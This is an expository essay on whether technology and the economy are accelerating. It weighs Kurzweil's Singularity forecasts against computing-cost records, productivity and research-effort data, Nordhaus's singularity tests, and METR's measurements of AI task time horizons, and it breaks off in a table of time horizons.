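Kurzweil based his 2045 date for the Singularity on a different quantity, the total computing capacity that the world produces each year, which he expected to reach a billion times all human intelligence by then. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he considered the early 2030s but rejected them because he thought the changes of those years would not yet expand human intelligence deeply enough.

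A tenfold error in a threshold is worth 3.3 doublings, so its effect on the date depends on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Shift from a tenfold error | Shift from a thousandfold error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 18 months | 5 years | 15 years |
| 2 years | 6.6 years | 20 years |
| 3 years | 10 years | 30 years |

A thousandfold error is realistic. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil estimated that simulating the important details of every neuron and connection would take 10^19 calculations a second instead of 10^16. By his formula, $1,000 would buy that much in about 2031, eight years after it would buy 10^16. If the computing that $1,000 buys instead doubled every two years from 2023, the same increase would take 20 years.

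Kurzweil's 2001 projection also assumed that computers would come to do mostly the simple operations of neural networks, which he thought cost at least 100 times less than conventional ones. He estimated that a factor of 100 would shift the projected dates by about six years.

### Two centuries of computing costs

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus compared 253 devices, a larger record than Kurzweil's, ranging from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. He measured computing power relative to a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80.

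Because later machines did tasks that earlier ones could not, he had to join several measures. He used addition speed for the oldest devices, formulas that combined speed and memory for early computers, and standard test programs for recent ones. To check that errors had not built up at the joins, a colleague ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a desktop computer. By this test, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, close to the 410 billion in the joined series.

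Between 1850 and 2006, the inflation-adjusted cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion, with nearly all of the decline coming after the Second World War. Earlier progress had been modest. In a 1909 comparison by Burroughs, the company's adding machine was six times as fast as a clerk. In Tokyo in 1946, an abacus champion beat the US Army's best local operator of an electric calculator in four of five contests. A statistical test placed the break in the trend at 1944, although neighbouring years fitted almost as well.

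Nordhaus estimated a separate rate for each decade after World War II. The table shows how long the cost of computing would take to halve at each of his rates, alongside the doubling time from Kurzweil's formula at the middle of each period.

| Period | Nordhaus: years for cost to halve | Kurzweil's formula: years to double |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Over 100 | 4.1 in 1900, falling to 2.4 in 1945 |
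| 1945–1955 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Nordhaus estimated that progress jumped in the 1940s, slowed for four decades and jumped again in the mid-1980s. He could not explain the slowdown. This uneven pattern differs from Kurzweil's formula, in which doubling times shrink smoothly.

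These dates also fit poorly with Kurzweil's claim that each new technology speeds up progress. The first jump came when relays and vacuum tubes replaced mechanical parts, but progress was slowing as transistors replaced vacuum tubes around 1960 and as microprocessors arrived in the 1970s. The second jump came well into the microprocessor era, without a change of technology.

The two records disagree most about the years before 1950. Kurzweil's doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 would make computing about 10,000 times cheaper, while Nordhaus's rates imply a factor of about 12. Nordhaus considered the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12 of 32 technologies from before 1940, and estimates of early machines' performance differed by as much as a factor of three. Errors of that size can't explain the whole gap, so much of it must come from how the two men measured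 the machines and which ones they counted, which in Kurzweil's case were 49 "famous" ones.

The choice of measure matters for recent decades too. In the US government's price index for personal computers, prices halved about every 2.4 years between 1990 and 2004. By Nordhaus's measure, the cost of computing halved every 1.2 years between 1990 and 2002. One reason for the difference is that the official index was based on component prices rather than the machine's speed. Another is that computer buyers pay for more than calculation. In late 2005, an $809 desktop contained a $218 processor, and the rest of the price covered costs including disk drives, software and assembly. If an estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain is off by a factor of ten, the predicted date of reaching it shifts by four years at Nordhaus's rate and by eight at the government's.

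### One break or steady acceleration?

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested whether growth in computing and related technologies was exponential. Their six data series, five of which began in the nineteenth century, covered the storage, transmission and processing of information, with performance and cost measured separately for each. They kept only the machines that set a new record, and allowed for serial correlation in the errors.

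Their main curve was equivalent to the power equation, percentage growth rate = s × y^B, with the feedback exponent B left free. Growth is exponential when B = 0. In all six records B was significantly above zero, so the percentage growth rate itself rose and they could reject exponential growth. Taken literally, the fitted equations have finite-time singularities, but the dates were too uncertain to mean anything.

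They then tried two alternatives, Kurzweil's doubly exponential curve and a pair of exponentials joined at a single break. By the Bayesian information criterion, the curve with a break scored better than the hyperbola on five of the six records, and the doubly exponential curve scored worse than the hyperbola on four. All the differences were too small to establish which curve was best. Growth had sped up over the period as a whole, but the records were not enough to tell whether it had done so gradually or all at once.

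A calculation with Kurzweil's own formula shows why this is so hard. Take one exponential that doubles every 2.8 years until 1957 and another that doubles every 1.55 years after that. Together they stay within a factor of 1.9 of his formula for the whole twentieth century, while computing per dollar grows 250-trillion-fold. Estimates for a single early machine can differ by more than that. But the forecasts soon separate:

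| $1,000 buys the power of | Kurzweil's formula | Two exponentials, break in 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain | 2023 | 2035 |
| All human brains | 2049 | 2087 |

Nagy and colleagues were wary of the curve with a break, although it scored well. If the trend can change once, it could change again, so the curve is little help in forecasting. They also quoted the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that people can tell almost any story by choosing where to divide a record. That objection is fair when a break is found only by fitting curves, but the break in the 1940s has independent support, because electronic components and stored programs both arrived in that decade. The jump in the mid-1980s has no such explanation. It is as much a problem for the single-break curve as the long slowdown before it is for steady acceleration.

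More recent data could show which curve fits better. Nordhaus's record ends in 2006, and Nagy and colleagues took theirs from a database published that year, so neither covers the chips that now run AI. Under Kurzweil's formula, computing per dollar would grow about 1.2 million-fold between 2006 and 2026. Doubling every two years would give a thousandfold increase. Past rates don't settle which to expect, because twenty years at Nordhaus's rate for 1985–1995 would give growth of nearly 3 million-fold, while twenty years at his rate for 1975–1985 would give only 75-fold.

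### Testing rival laws on 62 technologies

The 2011 study only fitted curves to past data. Much of the same team then tested forecasts in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013). They collected cost and production records for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy equipment and beer, with each record covering 10 to 39 years. They fitted six proposed laws to the early part of each record, forecast the later costs, and repeated this from every possible starting date.

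Two of the laws matter most here. A generalized Moore's law assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

cost = constant × (cumulative production)^(−w)

Wright's law produced the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The other formulas used annual production or combined several influences. Nordhaus had proposed one that included both time and cumulative production. As in other cases, the extra parameter improved the fit to the early data but worsened the forecasts, which were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped the formula from the final comparison.

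Moore's law, which relates cost to time, and Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production, did about equally well because production usually grew exponentially. In that case, the exponent in Wright's law, w, is the rate at which cost falls divided by the rate at which cumulative production grows. If cost falls by 10% a year while cumulative production grows by 20%, w is 0.5. Cumulative production then doubles about every three and a half years, each doubling cuts cost by 29%, and both laws predict the same costs. Across the 62 technologies, the measured values of w were very close to this ratio of rates. In a later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

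Under Moore's law, costs keep falling as time passes, but under Wright's law they fall only as fast as people make more of the product, so a slowdown in production would slow progress. The data could hardly test this difference, because production rarely fell much in any of the records.

In their hindcasts, Nagy and colleagues found exponential improvement in many fields, from beer to offshore gas pipelines, though at much slower rates than in computing. This contrasts with Bill Gates's remark that such improvement is rare and that information technology has "spoiled" people into expecting it. Computing's ordinary exponential curve doesn't contradict the group's 2011 result, because a record of 39 years or less is usually too short to show a gradual change in the growth rate.

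### How far off a forecast is likely to be

A straight line drawn through past prices gives no idea of how wrong it may be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

this year's log cost = last year's log cost + average change + random shock

In a random walk with drift, a bad year shifts all later costs, whereas in an ordinary trend fit cost returns to the trend line. The drift is the average change in cost, which is negative when a technology improves. The forecast starts from the latest cost and extends the drift, which depends only on the first and last costs in the record.

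The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, adding K² to the variance each year, where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, and this error grows in proportion to the length of the forecast. With m years of past changes and a forecast τ years ahead, the variance of the error is:

K²(τ + τ²/m)

Suppose K is 0.2, meaning that costs typically stray about 20% from the trend in a year, and the forecaster has 20 years of data. For a forecast ten years ahead, the variance is 0.04 × (10 + 100/20) = 0.6. The standard deviation is the square root, 0.77. Since this is the error in the logarithm of cost, the typical error in cost is a factor of e^0.77, or about 2.2. For a forecast 20 years ahead, the variance is 0.04 × (20 + 400/20) = 1.6, and the typical error is a factor of about 3.5. At either horizon, about a third of forecasts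 would miss by more than the typical error.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 hindcasts on 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with time about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice the predicted size. The main reason is that shocks are not independent, and a year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. A version of the formula that allows for this matched the hindcasts well. In the example, this version raises the typical errors to 2.8-fold after ten years and 5.5-fold after 20.

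When a technology improves quickly, a given error in its forecast cost means a smaller error in timing. For transistors, K is 0.24 and log cost fell by 0.50 a year. By the basic formula, a 20-year forecast would typically miss the cost by a factor of 3.8, but the date on which transistors reached a given cost by only 2.7 years. Solar panels improved more steadily, with a K of 0.15, but their log cost fell by only 0.10 a year. Their typical cost error is smaller, at a factor of 2.3, but the error in the date is 8.5 years. These figures support Kurzweil's view that fast exponential growth makes predicted dates robust, as long as the average rate does not change.

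The hindcasts give weaker support to forecasts of a Singularity. They reach only 20 years ahead, while Kurzweil's date of 2049 was 48 years away when he published it. Farmer and Lafond also found some evidence that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years. They removed 13 of their original 66 technologies because the costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, but a forecaster at an early date would not have known which ones to remove. Nuclear power was one of the 13, and for decades expert forecasts of its cost in the US were about three times too low.

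### Why most technologies improve more slowly

The rates in Farmer and Lafond's data range from rapid improvement to none at all.

| Technology | Average yearly change in log cost | Years for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.8 |
| Hard disk drives | −0.58 | 1.2 |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 1.4 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | −0.45 | 1.5 |
| Solar panels | −0.10 | 7 |
| Polystyrene | −0.06 | 12 |
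| Beer (Japan) | −0.03 | 23 |
| Milk (US) | −0.02 | 35 |
| Crude oil | +0.01 | No clear change |
| Nuclear electricity (US) | +0.13 | Cost rose |

Only five of the 53 technologies that clearly improved did so by more than 0.12 a year. They are the first four in the table and laser diodes.

Computing is unusual in that making its parts smaller improves almost everything about them. Smaller transistors are faster, use less power and cost less per calculation. A smaller device can also store the same number as a larger one, so engineers could keep shrinking the parts without making the product less useful. Most other products have to deliver a certain amount of material or energy. A power station, for example, must burn at least a certain amount of coal for each unit of electricity. Better equipment can reduce waste, but it can't remove the need for fuel. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity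 and Implications for the Future* (2010) distinguishes commodities such as coal from technologies for this reason. Over 150 years, the inflation-adjusted price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three, with no long-term trend.

Exponential improvement isn't limited to digital products. Many chemicals among the 62 technologies became exponentially cheaper, and a watt of solar capacity became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013. Some writers still use the distinction between digital and physical products to explain which ones improve exponentially. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, from MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, quotes the book *The Second Machine Age* as saying that batteries haven't improved exponentially because they are "chemical devices, not digital ones". Adding digital parts to a product also doesn't make its other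 parts improve as fast as chips do.

Part of the gap between computing and other major technologies comes from measurement. The records measure cost per unit, and a television set is one unit whether it is a small early model or a much better recent one, so the figures understate progress in goods whose quality has risen. But this can't explain the whole gap. According to Nordhaus, the price of electricity fell by 6% a year relative to wages in the half-century after it arrived. The price of computing fell by 47% a year on the same basis in the six decades after the Second World War.

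### What cheap computing did for the economy

Computing power grew much faster than the economy in the late twentieth century, which suggests that computing alone does not determine the pace of economic change. Nordhaus estimated that computing power per hour worked in the United States rose about a trillionfold between the middle of the century and 2005. Over roughly the same period, the growth of world output slowed. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* puts US productivity growth between 1971 and 2000 about two orders of magnitude below the growth in transistors per chip.

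Computing improved quickly for decades before it mattered much to the economy as a whole, partly because computers were a small share of the capital stock. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of US capital in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000. As a first approximation, Nordhaus assumed that the benefit from improving a type of capital is proportional to its share of the capital stock. On that assumption, the same rate of improvement would have added about 23 times as much to economic welfare in 2000 as in 1945.

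The value of an additional calculation also falls as calculations become cheaper. When computing was expensive, people saved it for tasks like designing weapons and forecasting the weather. As the price dropped, they used it for tasks that had not been worth the cost. Nordhaus thought the value of additional computing had probably fallen about as fast as its price. A trillionfold increase in the number of calculations therefore raises their total value by much less than a trillionfold.

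Kurzweil called computing power "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence and thought software mattered even more, but his price curve does not measure progress in software.

The curve also leaves out the money and research needed to sustain progress. Jurvetson reported that the cost of a chip factory was doubling every three years, and the research needed for each doubling of transistors has also grown. The price of computing can therefore fall steadily while the effort needed to lower it rises.

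## Productivity and research effort in modern economies

Computing has improved much faster than most technologies, so its record can't show whether technology as a whole is accelerating. Economists usually judge that by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. It rises when the same workers and machines produce more.

### Technology as a residual

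Nobody measures TFP directly. As The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* explains, it is a residual, the part of economic growth that remains after subtracting the growth of capital and labour:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

*Total Factor Productivity* (2026), a release from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), gives the figures for American private business outside farming. In 2025, output grew by 2.6%, capital by 2.7%, and labour, adjusted for the mix of workers, by 1.1%. Weighted by their shares of total costs, about three-eighths for capital and five-eighths for labour, the inputs together grew by 1.7%. The remaining output growth is TFP growth, which BLS reports as 0.8% rather than 0.9% because it rounds each figure separately.

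An economy can grow because people work longer hours or build more factories. The growth left after subtracting these contributions, called total factor productivity (TFP) growth, should roughly measure the contribution of better technology. If technology were accelerating as the hyperbolic curves require, the percentage growth rate of TFP would rise each decade.

The residual also includes economies of scale, the movement of workers between industries and any errors in the data. Machines that stand idle in a recession still count as capital, which lowers measured TFP. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows TFP growing by 3.9% in 2021 and shrinking by 1.1% in 2022. Technology did not get worse in 2022, so only averages over many years are informative.

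### The slowdown since mid-century

US total factor productivity grew fastest in the middle of the twentieth century. Jones and colleagues estimate that the underlying growth rate was about 1.5% a year until the 1930s, rose to around 2%, and has gradually fallen since the 1970s. Philippon used a series that adjusts for workers' education and how hard firms run their equipment. In that series, growth fell from about 2% in the early 1950s to 0.5% after 2010.

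The official figures show a brief revival around 2000:

| Period | TFP growth per year | Growth in output per hour per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| 2000–2007 | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| 2007–2019 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 2019–2025 | 1.0% | 2.2% |

The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, attributes the revival to information technology and calls it a temporary break in a stagnation that began in the 1970s. Even during the revival, TFP grew more slowly than in the early 1950s.

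Output per hour grew by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, close to the average of 2.2% since 1947, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). But output per hour can rise without better technology, when firms give each worker more equipment or run it harder. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that TFP adjusted for how intensively firms used their workers and machines grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, when output per hour grew by about 2.5%. One weak year doesn't establish a new slowdown, but it doesn't support claims of a technology boom either.

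Other rich countries have fared worse. Productivity in the euro area was catching up with US productivity for decades after the Second World War, but has fallen behind since the mid-1990s. Japan's productivity growth has slowed even more sharply.

### Have the great inventions already happened?

The economist Robert Gordon gave the best-known pessimistic explanation in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He argued that inventions including electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water transformed almost every part of daily life between 1870 and 1970. Many of those changes, such as first supplying a house with water and electric light, can happen only once. The speed of travel rose from that of a horse to that of a jet, then stopped rising. By his estimates, US TFP grew by 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970, 0.6% from 1970 to 1994, 1.0% over the next decade and 0.4% after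 that. In his view, computers changed a narrower part of life, mostly communication, entertainment and office work.

Gordon's account fits the timing of the slowdown but is weaker as a forecast, because it depends on nobody inventing something as important as electricity. A writer in 1870 could not have listed the inventions of the next hundred years. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think AI already has the features of a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to further inventions.

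A more hopeful explanation is that statisticians have missed much of the progress. Official output includes little of the value of a free map or video call, and statisticians have difficulty comparing the price of a new product with the price of the one it replaces. Smith cites studies that found large gains to households from online shopping and good internet access. The economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the way statisticians handle discontinued products had hidden roughly half a percentage point of annual US growth between 1983 and 2013.

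However, mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if it has grown. To explain the whole fall in TFP growth from 2% to 0.5%, unmeasured growth would have to be 1.5 percentage points a year larger after 2010 than in the early 1950s. Statisticians in the 1950s also missed a lot, including much of the benefit of antibiotics. The economist Chad Syverson calculated in 2017 that the slowdown since 2004 had cost the United States about $3 trillion a year in output, and that published estimates of what internet products were worth to consumers were far lower. He also found that productivity had slowed in dozens of countries, and that the slowdown was no larger in those that relied most on information technology. Mismeasurement probably makes the level of progress look too low, but it explains only a small part of the slowdown.

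### Equal steps or equal percentages?

Philippon argues that the American productivity slowdown is an illusion created by expecting exponential growth. If US total factor productivity in 1947 is set at 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. That increase was 2.45% growth in the first year but only 0.9% by 2019, when the trend line had reached 2.76.

He tested this by fitting a straight line and an exponential to the years 1947 to 1983, then forecasting 1984 to 2019. Both fitted the early period about equally well, but the line gave a much better forecast. The test needs so many years because the two curves are hard to tell apart over the early period. An exponential that meets Philippon's line in 1947 and 1983 is never more than about 5% below it between those years, but by 2019 it has reached 3.5, which is 28% above the line.

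Philippon then repeated the comparison with forecasts made year by year, each using only earlier data, for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019. The straight line gave smaller errors in every country. Over ten years, the exponential's errors were 30% to 60% larger on average. The exponential usually did worse because, after a run of good years, it predicted compounding that did not happen. Even in Taiwan, where TFP grew about fivefold between 1955 and 2017, the increases were close to linear.

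Jones, Philippon and a third author have since tested the idea more strictly. They let the trend in each model drift over time and updated each model's probability as its forecasts succeeded or failed. Even when they started in 1890 with a strong presumption in favour of exponential growth, the probability of the additive model was close to 1 by 2022, though data up to 1960 were inconclusive. Professional forecasters' predictions also fitted the additive model better. The additive model was ahead in most of the 23 countries, a slightly weaker claim than Philippon's earlier one that it was ahead in all of them.

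The models imply different things about how inventions build on one another. Philippon imagines that the productivity boom of the 1930s, which he links to electricity, had come 20 years earlier. If growth compounds, every later advance would have started from a higher base, and output per hour today would be about twice as high. Under additive growth, GDP would be about 15% higher. He finds the doubling implausible. He points out that a microscope may help researchers find new medicines, but for growth to compound, the medicines would have to help make better microscopes.

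A commenter in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon’s paper on TFP growth being linear* cites a critique which concluded that exponentials fit longer records better in a fair comparison, and that the linear model's recent success came more from how it handles random shocks than from how it handles growth. Philippon's findings partly support this objection. Yearly changes in US TFP were about as large in absolute terms before the Second World War as after it, but as percentages they were about three times as variable before the war. A model with shocks of constant absolute size will therefore score better whatever the trend. This weakens the probabilities in the later paper, but it matters less for Philippon's original test, which compared two forecasts with what happened.

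The longer record also contains jumps that neither model could have predicted. Jones and colleagues estimate that US TFP, set at 1 in 1890, rose by about 0.02 a year until the 1930s and by about 0.07 a year by 1950. Over several centuries, a series of such jumps could look like exponential growth, or faster. Jones and colleagues also accept that they can't reject curves that bend upwards less than an exponential.

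If TFP grows linearly, output per hour rises by larger and larger amounts, because better technology makes it worthwhile to install more capital. Its percentage growth still falls towards zero, so people would keep getting richer without explosive growth.

### More researchers for the same progress

TFP growth has slowed even though far more people do research than in the 1950s. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two parts:

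growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity here means percentage growth per effective researcher. The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wages of highly skilled workers, so that higher pay does not count as more research.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years, as its main example. Sustaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s.

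| | Early 1970s | Mid-2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in transistors per chip | 35% a year | 35% a year |
| Effective researchers | 1 | 18 |
| Growth per unit of research | 35% | 1.9% |

The number of transistors per chip grew at a steady rate over the whole period. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year, and the industry made up for it by doubling its research effort about every ten years. If effort had stayed at its early level while research productivity fell just as fast, growth would have dropped to about 2% a year. In practice it would probably have dropped less, because slower progress would have left more easy improvements to make.

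Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern elsewhere. Crop yields kept rising at a fairly steady rate while research on them multiplied. For corn, research productivity fell by 6% to 10% a year, depending on how much agricultural research they counted. For new drugs approved in the United States, it fell by about 3.5% a year. For cancer, years of life saved per clinical trial fell by nearly 6% a year, but years saved per scientific publication hardly fell.

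Across the US economy, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. At that rate, the United States must double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growth constant. A decline in a single field could simply mean that researchers should move to a newer one, as engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors, but the figures for the whole economy should include the gains from such moves. These figures are rougher than those for chips because, as Jones and colleagues point out, formal research spending covers only part of innovation, and data from before the Second World War are mostly missing.

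Critics dispute the study's use of the word "harder". Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an early version of the study, asked why anyone should be surprised that doubling a density of 32 million takes more people than doubling a density of 1. Research has become far more productive if its output is counted in transistors instead of percentages. Density rose about three-million-fold over the 43 years to 2014, so each doubling at the end added about three million times as many transistors as one at the start, with 18 times as many researchers.

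Both descriptions are correct, and which is more useful depends on the question. Percentages may not be the natural unit for judging whether researchers are accomplishing less. But a forecast that extends an exponential assumes constant percentage growth, which requires research effort to keep multiplying. The number of human researchers can't double every decade or so forever, since they would eventually outnumber everyone else. Whether machines could supply the additional effort depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. The economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, has built this rate into a model of growth.

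### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

An economic singularity might be detectable in advance. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) modeled how cheap information could produce one and derived six signs to look for.

The model depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. Suppose computers become cheaper relative to labour. If the elasticity is above 1, firms switch to them so readily that computers' share of total spending grows despite the lower price. If it is below 1, that share shrinks, and growth depends increasingly on whatever computers can't do.

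In *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes a simulation from the first version of the paper. The number of workers is constant, technology makes capital 10% more effective each year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation is constant, because an input's contribution to growth is roughly its share of income times its growth rate. If capital's share rises from 30% to 90% of income, the contribution of the yearly 10% improvement rises from about 3 percentage points to about 9. Higher output also pays for more capital, which speeds growth further.

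*Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes the six tests:

| Expected as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income nears 100% | Rising by about half a percentage point a year |
| Capital becomes very cheap | Outside computing, its price was falling slowly |
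| Capital grows relative to output | It was shrinking slightly |
| Information technology dominates the capital stock | Its share was rising, but dominance was over a century away |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing |

Wages accelerate in the model because workers become scarce relative to machines, even though workers' share of income shrinks. By Hanson's count, the data contradicted four of the six predictions. The data supported the other two, on capital's share and on information technology, but those trends were so slow that Nordhaus put any singularity no earlier than about 2100.

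Workers' share of business output has since fallen to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the BLS series began in 1947. The remaining 47.3% is mostly income from capital. If that share rose by half a percentage point a year, it would reach 90% in about 2112. Growth in output per hour has also risen, from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 to 2.3% since, so the first test no longer shows a slowdown. But this only returns growth to its long-run average, and the labour share can fall for reasons unrelated to computers, such as weaker competition between firms.

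The tests are a good check on whether an economic singularity is already under way, but they are less useful for dating a future one. Nordhaus extended slow trends in a straight line and modelled information technology as replacing labour gradually. If a new kind of machine could suddenly do most work, including research, the signs might appear only shortly before growth took off.

### What AI has added so far

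AI has affected the US economy mainly through spending on data centres. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that without investment in information-processing technology, the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of just 0.1% in the first half of 2025 (Lichtenberg, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, October 2025). Many readers took this to mean that AI was responsible for nearly all American growth.

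A year later, Furman estimated a much smaller effect. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to simulate a United States without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. He assumed that three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports. A server made abroad adds to investment, but GDP subtracts imports, so buying it leaves GDP unchanged. The 2025 calculation removed the investment but left the matching imports in place, so it made the rest of the economy look weaker than it was. Rising share prices also encourage people to spend more, which brings the total effect to about 0.6%.

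These are effects on demand, and a boom in building almost anything would produce them. An acceleration in technology would have to raise how much the economy can produce from the same inputs. Furman believes a small increase has begun, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of his estimate. Carollo and colleagues also think AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. They think the recent pickup mostly reflects changes that came before generative AI, and note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

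The clearest productivity gain is in the information sector, the industry closest to AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per hour there has risen unusually fast since generative AI arrived, far outpacing the economy as a whole. The timing is consistent with AI being the cause but doesn't prove it. If AI is the cause, national productivity could rise as other industries adopt it. Computers similarly improved for decades before they made up enough of the capital stock to noticeably affect national productivity.

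Forecasters expect a modest improvement in US productivity growth. *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (Kishor, 2026) reports that the median forecast for the next ten years rose from 1.3% a year in 2023 to 1.8% in early 2026, which is still below the average since 1947. Over a decade, the difference between the two forecasts would leave output per hour about 5% higher.

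## Measurements of AI progress

National productivity figures reflect progress in AI only after firms have put the technology to use. To measure how fast AI systems are improving, researchers test them directly, usually with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks.

### Why test scores level off

A benchmark score is normally the share of questions a system answers correctly, so it can't exceed 100%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions released in early 2025, the best system initially scored 13.4%. Google's Gemini 3.1 later scored 44.7%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. That is more than triple the initial score, but it can double only once more, however much AI improves. An older test, MMLU, is saturated, meaning that leading systems score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them.

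How quickly a score rises also depends on the test's mix of easy and hard questions. If most questions are about equally hard, the score rises sharply when systems reach that level, whereas the same progress produces a gradual rise if difficulty varies widely. Harder tests replace saturated ones, but a score of 40% on the new test and one of 90% on the old are not on a common scale.

### Computing a time horizon

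METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids the ceiling by measuring tasks by how long they take humans. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can grade the results. Each AI system then makes several attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve relating success to length:

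ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(task length)

Here p is the probability of success, so p/(1 − p) is the odds. The number α measures the system's ability, and β sets how quickly its odds fall as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the odds are even.

Suppose a system succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks (odds of 4 to 1), and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. Its odds are then 2 to 1 on half-hour tasks (67%), 1 to 1 on one-hour tasks (50%) and 1 to 4 on four-hour tasks (20%). The system's 50% horizon is therefore one hour, and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. In METR's original data, 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons.

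Now suppose that each new generation of the system doubles the odds at every length.

| Generation | 50% time horizon | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 | 2 hours | 67% |
| 3 | 4 hours | 80% |
| 4 | 8 hours | 89% |
| 5 | 16 hours | 94% |

Both columns measure the same progress, but the time horizon grows exponentially while the score on one-hour tasks levels off. A third measure, α, rises linearly, by 0.69 each generation. Whether AI progress is exponential therefore depends partly on the units. The time horizon is useful because people have some idea what an hour of work is.

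The term "time horizon" misleads many readers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the system works, and that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A system with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, who need longer than someone who already knows the project.

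### The record since 2019

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 systems.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
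| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The revised figure for the whole period is still based on old estimates for the earliest systems. For both sets of tasks, estimates that start later show faster growth but are based on fewer systems. The 95% interval for the revised figure since 2023 is 107 to 161 days.

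The trend changed when METR changed the tasks, even though the AI systems were the same. The original GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

| System | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
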